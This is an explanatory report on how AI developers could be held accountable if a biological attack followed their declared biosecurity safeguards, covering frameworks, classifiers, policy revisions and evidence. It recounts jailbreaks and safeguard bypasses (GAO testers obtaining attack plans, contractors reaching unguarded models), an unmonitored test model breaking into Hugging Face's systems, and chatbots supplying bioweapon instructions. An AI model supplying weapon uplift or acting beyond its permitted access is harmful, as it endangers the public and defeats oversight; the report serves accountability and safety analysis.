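# Accountability when a biological incident follows a developer's declared biosecurity safeguards

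## The declared safeguards and the question they raise

Since 2025 several leading developers of artificial intelligence have said publicly that some of their models might help a person make a biological weapon, and have described the protections they say they have in place against biological misuse. These protections are their declared safeguards. If a biological incident (an attack, attempted attack or release involving a pathogen or toxin) happened anyway, regulators, courts and legislatures would have to decide what the developer owes, and whether its earlier statements leave it better or worse off than a competitor that said nothing. Nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological attack to an AI model's help, so the available evidence comes from episodes that ended without harm, lawsuits over other kinds of injury, and older disasters in industries that had given assurances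 of safety.

### Frontier models and the biological worry

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, debugging software or answering a graduate-level chemistry question. Developers make these models by deep learning. They pass very large amounts of text and other data through a network of simple mathematical units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to improve the output. Those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

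Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can filter and record conversations. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of that control. It cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts.

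The biological worry is mainly that AI models could give novices expertise they lack. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but a novice has to find it, understand it and work out what went wrong when a procedure fails. A model can gather the material, fit it to the person's situation and answer follow-up questions. It can also supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI warned that the abilities that speed up drug discovery could also help "people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats". The company added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though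 not an absolute one.

Models can now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and operate other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers belong to, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent combined with specialized biological software may have abilities that testing the two separately would not reveal.

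It is uncertain how much any of this adds to the real danger. Researchers try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond their other resources. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full abilities.

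In a real laboratory, however, help from AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks, according to a randomized trial of 153 people in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since a person can answer questions well and still fail at laboratory work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, shows a clear overall rise in scores on biologically relevant tests across successive generations of models, even though some newer models score below older ones because their safeguards block risky tasks.

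### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each level of capability requires. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

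In most frameworks, the developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer promises to add stronger protections before release or hold the release back. For biology, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy a weapon. OpenAI's equivalent, which it calls High capability, is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice seeking to cause severe biological harm.

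Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line is hard. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills and then argue about how far the results carry over. Developers have therefore taken precautions before they were sure. Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security and misuse protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI began treating models as High capability in biology in July 2025, starting with ChatGPT Agent. It was still doing so in August 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 August update* gave two new models the same label.

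With these steps, the developers began to rely on their safeguards for safety. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that OpenAI had previously been able to say its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and that with ChatGPT Agent it relied on its safeguards for the first time. A broken filter does little harm when a model is too weak to help an attacker, but once the developer can no longer say this about its model, safety depends heavily on whether the filter works.

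Developers rely mainly on four kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests or to answer them only in general terms. Classifiers are separate AI models that scan what the user types and what the main model writes, and block harmful material as it appears. The version described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology and a slower model that checks whether the answer is safe to show. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in a person's use over time, with human reviewers who can ban the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police. The fourth safeguard is protecting the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run a copy without the other three. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems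 and a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights.

Developers stack these layers because each one misses things. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, the model alone responded safely to about 88% of hard prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates. The slower of the two classifiers caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a set OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and roughly a third of what it flagged there was harmless. A safeguard can therefore run exactly as its developer described and still let something through, though these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, where most questions are far easier to judge. There is also no agreed combination of safeguards to compare a developer's choices with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists limitations for each technique but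 does not recommend a combination.

### An imagined incident and four developers

Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot while preparing a biological attack. The attack kills 9 people, seriously injures 31, and costs $700 million. Investigators know the attacker used the chatbot, but they do not yet know whether the attack would have failed without it.

The size of the attack matters because safety frameworks concentrate on severe, large-scale harm, and a developer might argue that an attack with 9 deaths falls outside what it promised to prevent. The attacker's pattern of use also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded, after consulting biosecurity experts, that a person would need to return to a model repeatedly over a long period to get dangerous help from it; OpenAI estimated weeks or months. If they are right, the developer had many chances to catch this attacker through monitoring,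 and it may hold a long record of the conversations.

The chatbot's developer could be any of four companies:

- Developer A had declared safeguards, and they were running as described. The attacker got past them.
- Developer B had declared safeguards that were not running as described. Perhaps a classifier was switched off on one product, or nobody was reading the alerts that the company said its staff reviewed.
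- Developer C had declared nothing. It may have had good protections, poor ones or none, but it made no public statement to compare them with.
- Developer D had published a strong promise and weakened it before the incident. Its conduct on the day matched its current policy and fell short of the earlier one.

None of the four is far-fetched. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that not every organization would take the precautions it was taking, which is Developer C's situation. As for Developer D, Anthropic's public log (2026) shows eight versions of its framework since 2023, including a comprehensive rewrite. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of dropping an early commitment that its spokesperson called outdated.

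A and B look the same from the outside on the first day, because in both cases a company said it had protections and an attacker used its product. Telling them apart requires internal evidence of the settings in force at the time, the alerts that fired, and what the staff did about them. Even B's managers may have believed that everything was working.

### Who could hold them to account

Regulators would start from the published framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. B is therefore in the most direct legal trouble. C's silence is also risky, because if C is large enough for the law to cover, it has already broken the law by publishing nothing. Companies have also blurred the distinction between voluntary pledges and legal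 duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and they would ask whether the company misled the people who used or paid for its product. B is again the obvious target. D is a harder case, and much would depend on how openly it announced the change. Investors have a narrower complaint, that they paid too much for their shares because they believed a false assurance. They too would look first at B and D. They would have to show that A said something untrue to have a case against it, and a successful attack would not be enough to show that.

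Victims and their families are in a different position, because most of them will never have read a safety framework. Their claims would depend mainly on whether the developer took reasonable care and whether its model contributed to the attack. They could bring such claims against any of the four developers, even though A kept its commitments and C never made any.

Legislatures do not usually settle who pays for a past attack, but they can turn a pledge into a legal duty or shield companies that meet set conditions. C's case would probably put the most pressure on them to act, since remedies for a broken promise do not apply to a company that made none. The public can stop buying from a company and put pressure on everyone else. It may also care little about the difference between A and B.

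### Why a declaration cuts both ways

Declared safeguards are evidence of care. A developer that consulted experts, tested its model, built several layers of protection and published an account of the work can show a court what it did and when. The same documents are also evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. The first pathway to harm in OpenAI's analysis for ChatGPT Agent is a novice who acquires or creates a known biological threat with the model's help and deploys it. If the attacker in a hypothetical incident were a novice, this pathway would closely match the attack, and a company that had written such an analysis could hardly call the attack unforeseeable.

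Admitting that safeguards are imperfect can also help a developer in one case and hurt it in another. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its first version of the ASL-3 protections would "almost certainly not be perfect". If an attorney general accused the company of deceiving its customers, that sentence would help its defense because it had warned them. A victim's lawyer would quote the same sentence as proof that the company released the model knowing the protections had gaps. Anthropic could reply that no protection is perfect, and that it adopted these before establishing that the model needed them. That reply has some merit, since foreseeing a possible defect is different from knowing of one, but the company would be conceding that it had foreseen the possibility.

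Developer C avoids such admissions, but its silence gives it only limited protection. By 2026 its competitors and an international panel of scientists had publicly described the risk, so C would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the attack, and it would have no published record of precautions to cite in its defense. Still, if courts treated declarations mainly as proof of foresight and gave little credit for the care they describe, lawyers would have good reason to advise companies to publish no more than the law requires.

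## Working out what the developer promised

An investigator has to establish what a developer promised before judging whether it kept that promise. This takes work because safety documents run to dozens of pages, mix facts with plans, and change as companies revise them. The investigator can make progress by asking, for each sentence, what would have to be true, of which model and on which date, for it to hold.

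### Five kinds of statement

Most sentences about biological safeguards fall into one of five kinds. A classification places a model above or below a capability threshold. A description of a control states that a protection exists and explains how it operates. An effectiveness claim states that the protection works. A conditional commitment has the form "if X, then we will Y". An aspiration expresses a hope or goal.

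Anthropic's May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 contains all five. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its system card for ChatGPT Agent together also contain all five. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards.

| Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | What an investigator would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | It "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 on Claude Opus 4 | It treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability, as a precaution | Test results and the record of the decision |
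| Description of a control | Classifiers "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time" | A fast filter picks out biology conversations and a slower model checks the answers | Settings and logs for the dates in question |
| Effectiveness claim | Its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model | The slower classifier caught about 84% of dangerous material in a difficult test set | Test methods, and results the company had before the incident |
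| Conditional commitment | No deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" | Whether the condition arose, and what the company then did |
| Aspiration | "we hope to rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it" | "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time" | Usually little, unless the company set a target and a date |

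A description of a control is the easiest kind of statement to test, once someone has filled in the details. For Anthropic's classifiers, the testable claim would be that a classifier was running during each of the attacker's conversations, on whichever product the attacker used, and could block what it caught. Anthropic also disclosed some exceptions. For example, it could exempt vetted organizations from certain classifier actions, so a missing block on an exempted account would be consistent with what it had published.

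Readers can easily overestimate what a control covers. In mid-2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. A company's general statement that it monitors its models could therefore be true without helping an investigator determine whether it monitored the run that led to an incident.

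A claim that safeguards are effective has to be judged against a standard, and Anthropic's policy at the time partly defined "robust". Testing had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. One successful attack does not disprove this, since the wording allows for occasional failures. Evidence that the company released the model after testers had repeatedly got past its safeguards would be much more damaging. Anthropic also aimed to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks" of discovering a new jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its protections. If the attacker used a jailbreak that the company had known about for six months, investigators could compare those six months with the stated aim.

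Remarks to the press also need careful reading. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said of the company's safeguards, "We basically need, like, near perfection." The representative was describing the standard the safeguards had to meet and did not claim that OpenAI had met it, though a victim's lawyer might present the remark as a promise of near-perfect protection.

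When a commitment is conditional, much of the argument is likely to be about whether the condition was met. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level above High. A model reaches it in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet said what those safeguards would be.

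The first test of that promise came in cybersecurity, where the framework uses the same words. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical abilities. OpenAI reported on August 18 that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until they met new security rules. Some Astra training continued under those rules. A critic could say that OpenAI had promised to halt and only slowed down. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the classification, and that the remaining work ran under safeguards it had by then specified. Both readings fit the framework's text, and a dispute over a Critical model in biology would depend on the same wording.

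Of a developer's statements, courts are most likely to dismiss aspirations as puffery, meaning language too vague or promotional for anyone to rely on. OpenAI's June 2025 statement on biology has several, including the remark that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. But a company can make a goal specific enough to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. By January 1, 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing the method's findings with those from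 several months of bounties. Anthropic judged its own success, but an outsider with access to both sets of findings could repeat the comparison.

### The limits the companies set

Anthropic called its activation of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". It was still evaluating whether the model needed them and might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if tests showed that it did not. A plaintiff therefore could not quote the activation as an admission that the model was dangerous.

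The classifiers blocked what Anthropic called "a narrow class of harmful information". At first they covered only biological weapons, even though the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a system's protections and so could support the long series of exchanges that it expected an attacker to need. It did not design the measures to withhold single, commonly available facts. If the attacker in the imagined incident had asked the chatbot only a few textbook questions, Anthropic could say that its safeguards were never meant to stop that.

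Anthropic's security standard also covered criminal groups, terrorist organizations and ordinary corporate spies, among others, but not state-backed programs that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that the company thought had comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model would not add much to what such groups could already do. These exclusions would matter if the attacker had used stolen weights, but not if they had simply opened an account.

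The developer's promise may also cover only harms above a certain size. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The imagined attack, which killed 9 people and cost $700 million, is far below both figures. Anthropic's current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

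An attack that kills few people may still fall within a developer's framework, because the biology thresholds concern what a model enables a person to do, and even a dangerous weapon may kill few people. OpenAI also wrote, in the footnote that defines severe harm, that its safeguards address many harms below that level. Arguing that the attack was too small to be covered is a better defense against a claim that the company broke its promise to minimize severe harm than against a claim that it misdescribed a classifier.

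### How the promises changed

Anthropic put a ninth version of its policy into effect in July 2026. OpenAI has revised its framework less often.

| Effective date | Version | Main changes relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version, with a promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3 |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI Beta | First version, limiting development and deployment by level of risk |
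| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Less prescriptive safeguard requirements; longer interval between full evaluations |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; new threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programs |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI 2 | New definitions of High and Critical; no more "low" and "medium" levels |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
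| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Mostly clarifications, including that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of risk reports |
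| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | New rules on the dates that risk reports cover and on disclosing redactions |

On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to exclude more insiders from the attackers the standard covered. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, with "sophisticated" meaning anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access. The main text still listed internal employees among the attackers covered, and readers had to consult a footnote to learn which employees it meant.

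Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. This explanation is reasonable for chatbot misuse, but the timing still invites suspicion because the company narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

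The argument over ASL-4, the next level up, lasted longer. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, by a freelance journalist, quoted the company's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 and pointed out that the policy in force in May 2025 did not define it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing.

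Anthropic's changelog helps settle this. It records that on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic explicitly dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Even under the old wording, Anthropic might have argued that it had not reached ASL-3, because it had adopted the protections only as a precaution. The journalist's complaint about visibility is harder to answer, because the main version history did not mention the change and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

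The 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic had previously promised to keep its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its competitors have not, which is when such a promise matters most.

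However, the new policy makes one quite firm commitment that applies to an attack by a novice using a known pathogen. Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, from May 2025. An investigator could compare those with the classifiers running on the day of the incident.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. If investigators found that OpenAI had weakened a biological safeguard for this reason, they could look for the announcement.

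In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The existing thresholds remained in use in the meantime, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, applied them to classify Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current protections for models from training through to release.

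### What the companies now declare about biology

Anthropic's current policy has two biological thresholds. The lower one closely follows the earlier threshold for ASL-3 and covers known kinds of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

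In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical in any category, so up to September 2026 OpenAI had not rated any model above High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30 for a model that specializes in the life sciences, covers eight biological and chemical evaluations. The model's safeguards include trust-based access, which limits it to users the company has reason to trust. If someone misused such a model, investigators would need to ask how the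 person got access as well as whether the classifiers worked.

### Finding the version in force

Investigators should start with the model and product the attacker used, then collect everything the developer had published about them by each relevant date. The framework alone is not enough, because system cards describe particular models, risk reports may cover all the models a company offers, and announcements and press interviews may contain further claims. Investigators need archived copies because web pages change. They should also compare the full texts of different versions, since a company's summary of its own changes may leave out an important one.

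An attack that takes months to prepare can span several versions of a developer's safety policy. Suppose the attacker opened an account with Anthropic on February 1, 2026 and attacked on June 1. Five versions of the policy would have been in force during those four months. Investigators would match each conversation to the documents that applied that day to find out whether the company had its controls in place. They would use the version in force when the model was released to judge whether the company should have released it. The choice of version can also affect whether the company broke California's SB 53.

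Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the protections described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and each can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic could therefore change a control soon after one report and disclose the change months later without breaking that promise, although it also says it should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If Developer B had switched off a classifier shortly before the attack, it might point to a clause like this, but it would need records showing that it knew about the change and was tracking it.

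Developer D's case depends on the difference between two versions of its policy. In this hypothetical, D promised in 2024 not to release a High capability model unless outside experts had confirmed that the safeguards worked. In 2026 it changed the sentence to say that it would "seek to involve outside experts where practical", and then released such a model without outside review. The release did not contradict the new policy, because D had turned a conditional commitment into an aspiration.

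The old sentence would still be useful evidence, because it shows what D once thought necessary and some customers may have signed up while it was in force. Investigators would want to know why D changed it. The revision could be innocent if D had found a better way to test its safeguards, but it would look much worse if D's staff had warned that the model would fail an outside review.

### How well companies have kept earlier pledges

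The record on voluntary pledges is mixed, and outsiders can see only part of it. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies joined in groups in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and insiders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, August 2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

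These low scores show that an outsider often cannot check whether a company kept its word. They do not show that companies broke about half their promises, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. After an incident, investigators would probably need internal records to determine whether a company kept its promises.

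In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published a short list of its own lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It responded partly by improving its tracking and partly by loosening the rules, for example by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In its current policy, it promises to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures, but that review will not focus on whether the safeguards achieved their purpose.

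## Establishing what failed and whether the model mattered

Once investigators know what the developer promised, they need to establish whether the safeguards were running as described, whether the model gave the attacker real help, and whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. One answer does not determine the others, since a developer can break its promise without its model helping anyone.

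The developer holds most of the evidence about its safeguards, but police and public health laboratories are more likely to hold the evidence about what the attacker did.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, deployment records and classifier alerts | The developer | Whether each control ran on the model and product the attacker used |
| Account and ban records | The developer, and any reseller in between | Whether staff had noticed the user, and whether a banned user came back |
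| Conversations | The developer or a business partner, with possible copies on the attacker's devices | What the attacker asked and received |
| Internal tests and risk ratings | The developer, and outside testers bound by confidentiality | What the company knew about the model's abilities and the gaps in its protections |
| Notes, purchases, materials and samples | Police and public health laboratories | Whether the attacker followed the advice, and whether it worked |
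| Controlled trials | Researchers, who usually publish them | How much models help people in general |

Some of this evidence may never have existed. Some business customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which nobody stores their conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a platform that used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking Claude. If an attacker used a platform like that, investigators might have to reconstruct the conversations from the attacker's computer. Other records may be deleted on a schedule, so investigators should tell the developer within days to preserve everything.

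### Were the safeguards running?

A developer may run several controls at once, and one could fail while another worked, so investigators need to check each of them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic backed up its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards.

Anthropic has disclosed one clear case in which a declared biological safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's August 2026 risk report, described how the classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people,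 but Anthropic conceded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker seeking a known type of weapon.

A setting meant only for internal use caused the failure by turning off the classifier's logging as well as its blocking. An investigator who looked only at the alerts would have found none and might have concluded that nobody had asked anything dangerous. A lack of alerts is weak evidence of that until someone has confirmed from the deployment records that the classifier was on.

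Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, provided the model missed nothing in the transcripts it did not flag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

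The lapse also undermined an earlier public statement. In February 2026, while the lapse continued, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among the protections for its most capable model, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since acknowledged that this assessment left out the contractor platforms, and it now rates the February risk as low. If one of those contractors had carried out the imagined attack, Anthropic would have been in Developer B's position, and investigators would have had to find out who at the company knew about the setting and when.

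In another failure, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but found out only through an outside tip.

Safeguards can also fail even when they are active and respond to an attacker. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, found this when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, the testers' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions. The testers got past them with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan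 from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

Two of the reported plans were for mass-casualty explosives and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. None was biological, so the tests did not measure how well the companies' biological classifiers work. They do show that a user may have received help even when the logs record a refusal or a suspension.

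Account bans raise a similar difficulty. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which the law did not require. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reported that outside experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". It was unclear whether people sending such prompts meant harm or were testing the chatbots.

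On this account, OpenAI's monitoring found the users, but its other protections had already failed to block some of the answers. Whether that contradicts the company's declarations depends on the individual conversations. For instance, a safeguard designed for weapons that could kill thousands might not cover a recipe for a simple poison.

Investigators have to search for every account the attacker may have used, including any opened after a ban. In a case unrelated to biology, OpenAI banned a user who later carried out an attack in Canada. It said the violations had not met its threshold for contacting the police because they had not shown "credible and imminent planning". The attacker kept using ChatGPT through a second account, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts associated with the platform that hid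 its users' conversations, but the operator was back within days.

### Did the model give real help?

A model gives an attacker real help when its answer is accurate and specific enough to act on, and the attacker acts on it. Transcripts are the obvious place to start, but experts can disagree about what they show.

In 2026, scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with reporters for The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. One scientist had asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist said the instructions were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice in some of the chats could help skilled biologists refine their plans.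 Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus by following instructions and was more concerned about experienced people.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

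Nobody can safely resolve this kind of disagreement by testing the instructions. After a real attack the evidence would be better, because the attacker would already have tried them. Investigators could compare the conversations with the attacker's purchases, notes and samples. These can match closely, as in a conventional weapons case where Anthropic found that a group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. In a biological case, the equivalent would be a step that kept failing, a conversation about the failure, and a success soon afterwards. If the attacker ignored the answer, or the answer was wrong, the conversation may have contributed nothing, even if it looks alarming in court.

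The developer's internal tests would show what kind of help it knew the model could give. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's account, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that fall. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Investigators would want to know what changed between the two ratings. New test results showing that the model was less capable than the company had feared would be a good reason to lower the rating, but complaints about refusals would not, because they don't show what the model can do.

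Outside testers may have findings that a developer has not published. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Times that a chatbot he was testing had described how to modify a pathogen and release it in public. Relman thought the protections the chatbot's developer added afterwards were insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. Investigators would probably need legal powers to obtain findings like these.

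Anthropic's September report is the fullest public account of how much a model helped with biological work that worried its developer. The company found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. The report also describes five cases.

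| Research | What the biological safeguards did | What Claude contributed, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design |
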